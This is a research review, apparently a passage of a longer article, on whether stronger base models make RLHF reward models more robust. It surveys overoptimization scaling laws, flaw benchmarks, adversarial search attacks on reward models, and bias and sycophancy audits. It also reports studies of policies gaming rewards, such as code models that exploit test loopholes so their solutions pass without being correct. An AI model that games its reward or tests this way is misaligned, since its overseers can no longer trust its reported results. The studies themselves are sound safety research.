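An implicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state before the answer, $h_x$, and a separate list of weights $U_v$ for each possible token $v$. Its preference for "Yes" over "No" depends on

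$$(U_{\text{Yes}} - U_{\text{No}}) \cdot h_x.$$

Training on the pair therefore changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No". The gap between "Sure" and "Nope" stays the same, even if the base model's representations encode that "Sure" means "Yes". The reward for "Sure" can even fall, because some of its probability shifts to "Yes". In practice, the problem is less extreme because training also changes the hidden states and long answers share many tokens.

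Razin and colleagues tested the explanation on six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, then paraphrased the test answers or translated them into another language. The models with a reward head were usually more accurate on these versions, so a reward head makes better use of the base model's knowledge that two wordings mean the same thing. Still, the GPT-4o paraphrases show that changes in wording can affect models with a reward head. The advantage also doesn't extend to every new subject, since implicit reward models did as well or better on mathematics and code.

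### Numerical scores and written judgments

A generative reward model keeps the word-prediction layer, as an implicit one does, but uses it to predict a verdict on the answer. In a simple version, the developer asks the language model whether an answer is good and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. The network computes this probability after processing the whole answer, and always for the same token. The weights for "Yes" work much like a reward head that already has useful values from pretraining. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about reward heads also hold for this design.

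A generative reward model can therefore judge answers before any preference training, but not necessarily well. In Wang and colleagues' comparison for Multi-Head ProbeRM, a prompted Qwen3-8B averaged 57.2% over the four benchmarks, while the scalar reward model they trained from it averaged 62.5%. Probes on Qwen3-8B's hidden states averaged 66.0%, even without preference training. In *Knowing Without Naming*, by contrast, a model's own judgment predicted its failures better than a probe did. The results may differ because that test concerned facts, while these benchmarks also depend on what people want from an answer. Labels or ratings can teach a probe what people want, but a short prompt may not convey it.

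Some of the generative models' errors were failures to give a usable verdict. A prompted Qwen3-4B scored 16.1% on a test of 1,000 teacher-judged answer pairs from educational software, far below chance, because ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts counted as errors.

Neither generative nor scalar reward models have a consistent advantage on questions unlike their training data. On the educational test, which differs from what most public reward models were trained on, two generative models with 7 billion parameters, trained to reason before judging, scored 53.7% and 54.3%. Four public scalar models of similar size scored between 50.1% and 56.5%. On RM-Bench, where style often conflicts with content, the two generative models scored 72.4% and 70.2%, and the scalar models scored between 67.6% and 71.3%. Writing out the reasoning helped the models resist misleading style slightly at most.

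The answers that a policy writes during training also differ from those in a preference dataset. In the SparseRM experiments, Liu and colleagues had policies generate their own preference pairs, used different reward models to discard bad pairs, and trained the policies on the rest. Policies trained on pairs filtered by GRAM, a generative reward model, scored 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than those trained on pairs filtered by a standard scalar reward model in all eight comparisons. On the original datasets, GRAM's accuracy was comparable to SparseRM's.

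However, a scalar design, the "generalizable reward model" discussed earlier, did just as well as GRAM. It beat GRAM in four of the eight comparisons and lost in the other four, though most of the differences are small enough to be chance. Its training preserves the base model's ability to write text. Preserving what the base model learned in pretraining may matter more for unfamiliar answers than whether the reward model writes out its judgment.

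### Reuse of pretrained features

Reward models built on a frozen base model reuse its features by construction. For other reward models, reuse is mostly an assumption. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest that most of a reward model's features already exist after pretraining, but they call this an "unsubstantiated hypothesis". SARM uses an SAE trained on the base model, but it does not establish reuse either. Zhang and colleagues then trained the layers beneath the frozen SAE, which could change the texts that activate each feature. They named the features only after this training and did not measure whether the features had kept their original meanings.

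Sun and colleagues came closer to measuring inheritance by testing how well SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct the hidden states of reward models built from it. The reconstructions were good in the first ten of the 32 layers, though replacing the hidden states with them still changed the reward scores by 0.65 to 1.14. Beyond those layers, the errors grew by orders of magnitude. Sun and colleagues think that preference training leaves the early layers largely the same but changes the later ones. Limitations of SAEs may explain part of the decline, since the SAEs that Riggs and Brinkmann trained directly on their reward model also worked poorly in its later layers.

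Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, where the evidence for reuse is good. Armstrong and colleagues found that correctness was easiest to read between 56% and 70% of the way through a model, or around layers 18 to 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. Inheritance is therefore best measured for surface features such as bold text. Correctness matters most to the optimists' argument. There is good evidence that a frozen base model provides a usable signal of it, but not that ordinary preference training keeps and rewards that signal.

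## Whether a stronger base model makes the reward harder to exploit

Training moves a policy toward the answers the reward model scores highest, including those it most overrates. If a stronger base model makes the score match the intended concept more closely, the policy should find fewer overrated answers, or the answers it finds should be overrated by less.

### How gold reward rises and falls

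The 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues is still the usual starting point for measuring this. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from the InstructGPT project to score 100,000 pairs of answers, and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. All the models started from pretrained GPT-3 models, and the policy also had instruction tuning.

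If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas describe the gold reward, one for best-of-N selection and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower the gold reward. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold reward for best-of-N peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with a value of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a value of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

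Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The gold reward under best-of-N then peaks at 1, at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates per prompt. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak reward to 2 and moves the peak to a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million candidates. A modest fall in $\beta$ can therefore make overoptimization impractical to reach with best-of-N. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

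One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of only 12 million parameters, the proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic, though. The proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge.

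### What changes as the reward model grows

Under both methods, $\beta$ decreased roughly with the logarithm of the proxy reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on size. The policy and the preference pairs were the same throughout, so the higher peak in gold reward came from the larger reward models.

Gao and colleagues explain the decline in $\beta$ by separating two kinds of error. One is noise. If the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero, then an answer with proxy reward $\hat{x}$ has an expected gold reward of

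$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, only half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. But the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold reward falls after its peak.

The other kind of error appears when optimization produces answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might always have been better in training, even though answers stop improving beyond some length. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to such errors, and they interpret the smaller $\beta$ of larger reward models as a sign that those models are more robust to them. This is among the best evidence for the optimists, since the larger models learned from the same labels as the smaller ones but stayed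 reliable under more optimization.

Other results from the experiment limit how much of this we can credit to inherited concepts. Reward models of every size were close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and the larger ones did not need substantially fewer to start improving. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. If the larger base models already contained the intended concept in an easily selected form, we would expect them to need less data, as in the earlier calculation where about 200 noisy labels were enough. Gao and colleagues say this threshold contradicts some of their internal findings and may be peculiar to their setup.

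They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. If this is right, a larger base model helps because it fits the labels better, and a developer could get the same protection by collecting more data.

The design also leaves out the problem that most worries the pessimists, the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues list this gap as a separate source of overoptimization that they did not measure. The gold model both supplies the labels and scores the result, so a proxy that reproduced all of the gold model's mistakes would show no overoptimization. The largest proxies were also the closest to the gold model in size and shared its architecture, which may have made its judgments easier to copy.

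Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had tested robustness with human labels in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two reward models' scores diverged as training went on, and larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. But, as Gao and colleagues point out, they increased the policy's size along with the reward model's, so either could have affected the result. Both halves of the data also came from the same labelers, so comparing the scores could not reveal a bias that the labelers shared.

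Two common safeguards are a KL penalty and retraining the reward model on new labels as the policy trains. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Retraining looks more promising. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to $d$, retraining $k$ times adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold reward. The gain is proportional to $\beta$, so the weakest reward models would benefit most.

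### How much optimization the preference data can support

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point. The average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

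$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The second term in the minimum comes from counting the responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so at best the policy can pick the highest of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average, and setting $n = 2pM$ gives nearly the same expression as the second term. The first term applies when the policy isn't allowed to move far enough to use everything in the data.

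If $p = 0.001$, $M = 300{,}000$, and $K$ is large enough not to matter, then $2pM$ is 600 and the gain is at most about $3.6\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to only about $4.2\sigma$. The formula also suggests that 300,000 comparisons can support optimization only up to a KL divergence of about 6.4, or best-of-N with about 1,600 candidates. Optimizing further cannot raise the limit, and it exposes the policy to more of the proxy's errors.

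The base model barely appears in this theory. Because the theory assumes independent rewards, learning that one proof is better than another gives no information about a third. A reward model that represents correctness could apply what it learned from the first two proofs to the third, but the theory allows for this only through $p$. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylized measure of how much the relevant responses overlap between prompts. If a stronger base model made each comparison relevant to ten times as many prompts, the effect in the formula would be the same as having ten times the data, and the limit would again rise from $3.6\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$.

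The earlier calculation about selecting a concept assumed the opposite, that one concept out of a million determined every label, and 20 comparisons were enough to find it. In Aouad and colleagues' model, 20 comparisons with $p = 0.001$ allow a gain of less than $0.3\sigma$. Real reward models fall between these two cases, so the bound does not limit what a reward model with the right concepts could achieve.

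The experiments show diminishing returns similar to those in the theory. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies built on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, selected among up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. A straight line in $M$ explained only 57% for the smallest.

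For the smallest proxy, plain $\ln M$ fit almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the data do not firmly establish the square root. The comparisons came in blocks of 300 per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit attributed to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts.

These fits describe how quickly each proxy improves with data, not how high it gets. A larger base model could still raise the whole curve through $a$ and $b$ without changing its shape. But within this range of sizes, the result makes it unlikely that a larger base model avoids the diminishing returns.

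### Flawed answers in professional disguise

Other researchers have tested finished reward models directly, without training a policy. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in which one answer is good and the other has a single flaw made to look respectable. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to include a specific flaw, and law students checked the results. The flawed answers are on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so length is a weak clue to which answer is flawed.

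Eight public reward models chose the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the average and the results for two of the five categories: flawed answers that rely on fake or unsupported authority, and answers to a different question.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average | Fake authority | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 67.5 | 56.6 | 52.2 |
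| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0 | 89.9 | 52.2 |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 74.2 | 55.1 | 88.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 82.8 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0 | 83.8 | 47.4 |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8 billion | 71.8 | 81.3 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 84.1 | 72.2 | 92.0 |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9 | 83.8 | 66.8 |

The 20-billion-parameter model did worse on average than one with 3 billion and one with 8 billion. The two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 12 points although both derive from Llama 3 models, so preference data and training probably matter a lot here. Malik and colleagues' results suggest the same, since their reward model trained on Skywork data was also unusually good at rejecting answers to a slightly different question.

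The two InternLM2 models allow a fairer comparison of sizes. The larger one was almost 10 points more accurate on average, with gains of 9 to 20 points in four of the five categories, but accuracy on fake authority fell from 89.9% to 83.8%. One guess, based on only two models, is that a larger model has learned more about what expert legal writing looks like, which would help with most flaws but could raise the scores of convincing imitations.

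Some failures resemble the earlier example, in which the score depended more on confidence than on truth. In one subcategory, the flawed answer leaves out caveats that the good answer includes. The GRM model chose the good answer in only 21.4% of these pairs, and FsfairX did so in 40.0%. The 20-billion-parameter model chose it in 77.1%, but its much smaller relative did nearly as well, at 74.3%.

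HARVE itself is a method of repairing the reward head, and its success suggests that many of these failures are not due to missing knowledge. For each reward model, Liu and colleagues took its worst professional subcategories and found training pairs in which it preferred the flawed answer. They averaged the differences between the hidden states of the flawed and good answers to get one direction per subcategory. They then reduced or reversed the head's weights along those directions:

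$$u_{\text{new}} = u - \alpha P u,$$

where $u$ is the reward head, $P$ projects onto the directions found, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Everything beneath the head stayed the same. On new pairs from its worst subcategories, the 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 53.2% to 85.5%, and all eight models improved. The hidden states must already have distinguished many of the good answers from the flawed ones, and the original head had weighted the distinction badly. However, the researchers did not train a policy with the edited reward models, so they don't know whether a policy would simply find other flaws.

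### Failures found by search

In RewardHackBench, whoever writes a flawed answer never sees the reward model's score. An attacker who can see the score is a harder test. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) started with pairs that the reward models ranked correctly and altered the rejected answer step by step, keeping the versions that scored best. An attack succeeded if the altered answer outscored the good one within 512 steps.

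They applied this to three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on instruction-tuned Llama models and trained on the same 26 million preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, by the kind of change allowed. For the last column, they added an unrelated sentence to the good answer and counted how often its score went up.

| Size | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence raised the score |
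|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0 | 86.3 | 95.0 | 0.46 |
| 3 billion | 57.3 | 68.3 | 89.7 | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 84.0 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 2.01 |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust to all three kinds of edit, while the largest, with 8 billion parameters, was about as vulnerable as the smallest. Unrelated sentences rarely raised the score, but they did so about four times as often for the largest model as for the smallest. Because the models had the same preference data, this comparison tests the effect of size better than RewardHackBench does. But the models differ in more than size, since the two smaller ones start from Llama 3.2 and the largest from Llama 3.1.

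An attack's success rate depends heavily on how much the attacker searches. Tamber and colleagues attacked a search engine's scoring model that had been trained to resist simple edits, and succeeded in 9% of cases with a small search and 78% with a larger one. A high success rate after a very long search doesn't mean a model is easy to fool, so it also helps to count the steps an attack needs. Attacks using character and word edits took an average of 347 steps on the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model, 198 on the smallest model and 215 on the largest.

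Training can improve robustness without a larger base model. Tamber and colleagues built their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and also trained some of them on altered answers, with a penalty whenever an alteration raised the score. The success rate of character and word edits fell from 93.3% to 62.7%, and that of gradient-guided swaps fell from 95.3% to 64.7%. Average accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, though they took more steps.

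They then used 8-billion-parameter versions to train policies. A language model acting as judge preferred the policies trained with the more robust reward models by 46% to 40% at one setting of the KL penalty and 46% to 43% at the other, and the rest were ties. These policies also stayed closer to their starting point. The advantage is small, but it persisted with a more heavily hardened reward model that was hardly more accurate than the ordinary one. Resistance to attack therefore seems to help training in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

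### Weak and strong graders during training

Training a policy is also a search for high scores, but it can only reach answers the policy might plausibly write. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed this search over time in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their setup, each medical or scientific question has a list of criteria, such as mentioning a particular side effect. A prompted language model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it accepts. The verifier has no reward head, so it is closer to a generative reward model than to a scalar one.

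The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers written before training, the weak verifier agreed with a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92.1%. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of criteria newly accepted by the verifier that all three panel members rejected.

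With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training.

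A nine-percentage-point difference in average agreement thus led to a much larger difference under optimization. On ordinary medical answers, the weak verifier had wrongly accepted about 10% of all criteria. By the end of training, most of the new credit it gave was wrong, because the policy had shifted toward answers that triggered the verifier's mistakes.

The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak verifier made about seven times as many. About a third of the errors came from accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, another third from crediting something the answer only implied, and the rest from accepting a related point instead of the one required.

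A stronger verifier also did not fix a poor list of criteria. Even with the strong verifier, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges who compared the answers without them preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to criteria that mostly reward answers for what they include and leave out important faults. A stronger verifier applies such criteria more faithfully, much as a better reward model could reproduce the raters' approval more exactly. The verifiers also come from different model series, so the comparison shows the value of a better grader but does not isolate the effect of a larger base model.

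### Stronger policies

A developer with a stronger base model will probably build the policy from it as well, and a better policy might be better at finding the reward's weaknesses. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a policy learns about its evaluator before starting to exploit it. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, using as the reward an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. The gold reward was a complete set of tests.

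At regular intervals during training, the researchers showed the model the same example solutions and asked whether each solved the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. Two language models scored the replies. The model crossed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting the evaluator at about step 47, and for explaining a loophole at about step 103. Sustained cheating began only at about step 164. By the end, 86% of solutions passed the incomplete tests, while the score on the complete tests had fallen from a peak of 0.49 to 0.12.

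Larger policies learned more about the evaluator and cheated more. For solutions that exploited a loophole, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered all three questions well in 10% of cases, the 7-billion one in 62% and the 14-billion one in 78%. Their final cheating rates were 8%, 48% and 65%. The improvement in answers from 7 to 14 billion parameters may partly reflect instruction tuning, because Beigi and colleagues also report 62% for the 7-billion model without instruction tuning, and 74% with it.

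Models did not always use the loopholes they understood, so a policy, like a reward model, can represent something that its behavior doesn't currently show. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored highest on the questions, at 82%, but cheated in only 48% of cases. When Beigi and colleagues switched the 14-billion-parameter model to the complete tests, its cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but it answered the questions about as well as before. After they restored the flawed tests, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 originally.

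The evaluator in this experiment was a fixed set of tests with three definite loopholes. A learned reward model has more weaknesses, and they are harder to describe. A policy can gradually come to exploit them without being able to say what they are.

Other studies don't find that larger policies exploit rewards more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-verifier experiment with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. With both, the share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had with the 7-billion-parameter policy.

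Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found less exploitation in larger policies. They trained image-reading models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using a crude reward that favored refusing to answer. A stronger model classified 42.6% of the smallest policy's outputs as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% of the largest's. But 54.9% of the largest policy's answers were worse than those of the model it had started from, so greater size did not make up for the crude reward. A reward that also checked the answer against a reference reduced that share to 26.4%.

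These results may disagree partly because some weaknesses are easier to exploit than others. Even a small model can refuse to answer, so Yao and colleagues' smallest policies easily exploited the reward. Beigi and colleagues' loopholes required knowledge of how test software works, which their smallest model may not have had. If so, a stronger policy matters most when the reward's remaining faults are hard to find, as we would expect them to be in a better reward model.

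### Why the tests disagree

Wang and colleagues found that reward models of every size did steadily better on answers with planted flaws as they were trained more. This is compatible with the attack results. Planted flaws are chosen without using the reward model, and they test how often such errors fool it, whereas an attack tests whether any answer that fools it can be found.

Suppose that a larger base model reduces the chance that a reward model scores a flawed answer too highly from 5% to 1%. A test with planted flaws would show a fivefold improvement. If an attacker can try 16 independent answers and keep the best, the chance of at least one success falls from 56% to 15%. With 1,000 tries, it is nearly 100% with either base model. Tamber and colleagues' search could score up to 256 candidates at each of 512 steps, or about 131,000 in total. A reward model could therefore become far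 more accurate without noticeably lowering the success rate of such an attack.

The result of optimizing a policy depends on how much the reward model overrates an answer relative to how rarely the policy would write it. Suppose that the starting policy writes one flawed answer for every 10,000 good ones, and that the reward model scores the flawed answers 1.5 higher. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, full optimization multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by $e^{15}$, so the policy ends up writing about 327 flawed answers for every good one. If the flaw were ten times rarer at the start, the policy would still end up writing about 33 for every good one. If the flaw were as common as in the first case but the scoring error were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the policy would write about one flawed answer for every 67 good ones.

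This may be why Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model helped, while Tamber and colleagues did not. The policies in Gao and colleagues' study stayed fairly close to ordinary text, where a larger reward model could shrink the errors that mattered. An attacker can use text that is far from ordinary, and neither the preference data nor the base model's pretraining necessarily keeps scores sensible on such text.

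The studies also held different things constant. Gao and colleagues varied only size, within one model family and with one set of labels. RewardHackBench compares finished products with different base models, data and training methods. A cleaner test would take reward models of several sizes from one family, trained on the same data, and test them all with planted flaws, attacks and policy training. The three Skywork models come close to being such a set. The test would also need a gold standard that doesn't come from the same labels. That is harder to get, because averaging several learned judges, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, wouldn't remove the mistakes they share.

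## Whether the faults of stronger reward models are harder to find

Without an independent gold standard, developers use held-out labels, human reviewers and other models to look for a reward model's faults. If a stronger base model removes the faults these checks catch but leaves the ones they miss, the results could steadily improve while developers still train policies on a bad reward.

### How to measure detectability

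The detectability of a fault is the probability that the developer's checks catch it if the reward model has it. If a reward model has $N$ faults with an average detectability of $D$, the developer will miss about $N(1-D)$ of them. Suppose a weak reward model has 100 faults and the checks catch 90% of them, missing 10. A stronger model has only 20 faults. If the checks catch 80% of those, they miss 4, but if they catch 40%, they miss 12. The stronger model's faults are harder to find in both cases, but it has more hidden faults than the weak model only in the second.

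Researchers could test this directly by training reward models from several sizes of base model in one family, using the same preference data. They would plant known faults in that data, such as labels that favor answers accepting a false premise, and record how often each auditing method caught them at each size. The faults would have to be planted because nobody can count the natural ones that auditors miss. The researchers would also need to choose between a fixed auditor, which would show whether the faults become subtler, and one that improves along with the reward model, which is closer to a developer's real situation.

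No published study appears to have measured whether the faults of stronger reward models are harder to find. The available evidence comes from audits of finished reward models, faults that reached users, and experiments on how well people and language models catch errors.

Held-out accuracy is a weak check for rare faults in reward models of any size. A fault that affects one test pair in 200 lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point, while the sampling error is about one point on a benchmark with 1,865 questions and a score near 75%. If the labelers share the fault, it can even raise accuracy, as in the earlier example of biased raters.

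### Biases in accurate reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bias After Another* that five public reward models, some of them among the best available, still had biases researchers had known about for years. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". When a correct answer began that way, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

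To test for sycophancy, the researchers took questions that the reward model got right, added a user's suggested answer to each, and checked whether the reward model then favored that answer. They also appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers, and measured whether the reward model preferred high confidence more often on questions it had judged correctly. In the last column of the table, 1 means a perfect correlation and 0 means no correlation.

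| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user (%) | Agreed with a right user (%) | Confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | 43.1 | 84.0 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 23.7 | 95.9 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 30.8 | 89.3 | 0.35 |
| Allen Institute (Llama 3.1 8B) | 58.3 | 99.6 | 0.27 |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 63.3 | 60.2 | 0.00 |

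The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, so the first two rows come close to a controlled comparison of base model size. The larger Qwen3 model sided with a wrong user much less often, which supports the optimists. The comparison is imperfect because each model was tested only on questions it could answer, and the larger one could presumably answer harder ones. The Allen Institute's model sided with wrong users almost twice as often as the Skywork model built on the same Llama release, so preference data and training matter at least as much as the base model here.

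These figures measure how common a fault is, not how easily a developer would notice it. A second experiment comes closer to measuring that. Fein and colleagues found directions in the hidden states that corresponded to length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, and removed them before the reward head computed its score. This reduced the targeted biases, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three corrections. A developer who watched only that benchmark would have had little sign that the biases existed or had shrunk.

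The developers of the newer models knew about length bias and had chosen their data to reduce it. On grade-school mathematics, some of these models had the opposite fault, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this is a general risk when a reward model relies on several correlated cues. Correcting its reliance on one cue can redirect optimization toward another, and a test for the original bias will show only the improvement.

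Another bias, related to how much an answer resembles a particular language model's style, would be nearly impossible to spot by reading answers. Fein and colleagues measured this resemblance by calculating how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others. Rewards correlated with this measure for every reward model they tested. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. The researchers needed probabilities from ten language models and thousands of answers to find the pattern.

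Sycophancy was easy to measure but hard to remove. Suppressing the direction associated with agreeing with the user made the reward models agree less with users who were right as well as those who were wrong, or made the models worse in other ways. A developer may therefore know about a fault in a reward model and still be unable to remove it without losing something useful.

### Turning a reward model into a written rubric

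The tests above look for biases that someone has already thought of. Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out what a reward model prefers without guessing in advance. In their method, ARGO, one language model writes a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria in plain English. A second language model then judges pairs of answers using that rubric. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write rubrics that bring the judge's preference probabilities close to the reward model's:

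$$\min_{\text{rubric}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{reward model}} \,\|\, P_{\text{judge with rubric}}\right)\right].$$

They applied ARGO to two reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The first model's rubric put concrete deliverables ahead of accuracy, calling them "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favored accepting the user's premise and confirming the user's view in a confident tone, and it penalized refusing to guess. The expert model's rubric instead penalized invented details and false claims of having used a tool. Some of these differences may arise because the two groups saw different prompts and answers.

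In a separate test, Sodhi and colleagues used a reward model trained on people's comparisons of web page designs. The rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred the more attractive of two pages even though its buttons were broken. The raters had compared looks, so the reward model was probably reproducing their judgments. Clicking the buttons would have exposed the problem, but testing the reward model on more of the raters' comparisons would not have.

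A rubric can also miss faults. The rubrics predicted about 76% of the choices that the ordinary users' reward model made on held-out pairs, and a rare fault could easily be among the rest. Each rubric also covers a whole domain, which may be too coarse when people want different things from a sales report and a legal document. Sodhi and colleagues do not compare reward models built on different base models, so ARGO can't show whether a stronger base model makes such faults easier or harder to find.

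### Two faults that reached users

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the cause of a rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" that began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not look alarming, and no evaluation score had dropped to prompt a search. The rise became much larger with GPT-5.4.

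The words clustered in answers written in the "Nerdy" style, one of several personalities that users could choose, which was a useful clue. This style accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs with and without the creature words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. A test of that reward on one randomly chosen dataset would have had about a one-in-four chance of showing no such preference.

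OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after the first clear signs. By then, the habit of using creature words had spread beyond that personality. During training, the words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to answers with it. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone identified the cause. A computer could count these odd words, but no such word marks a tendency to accept false premises.

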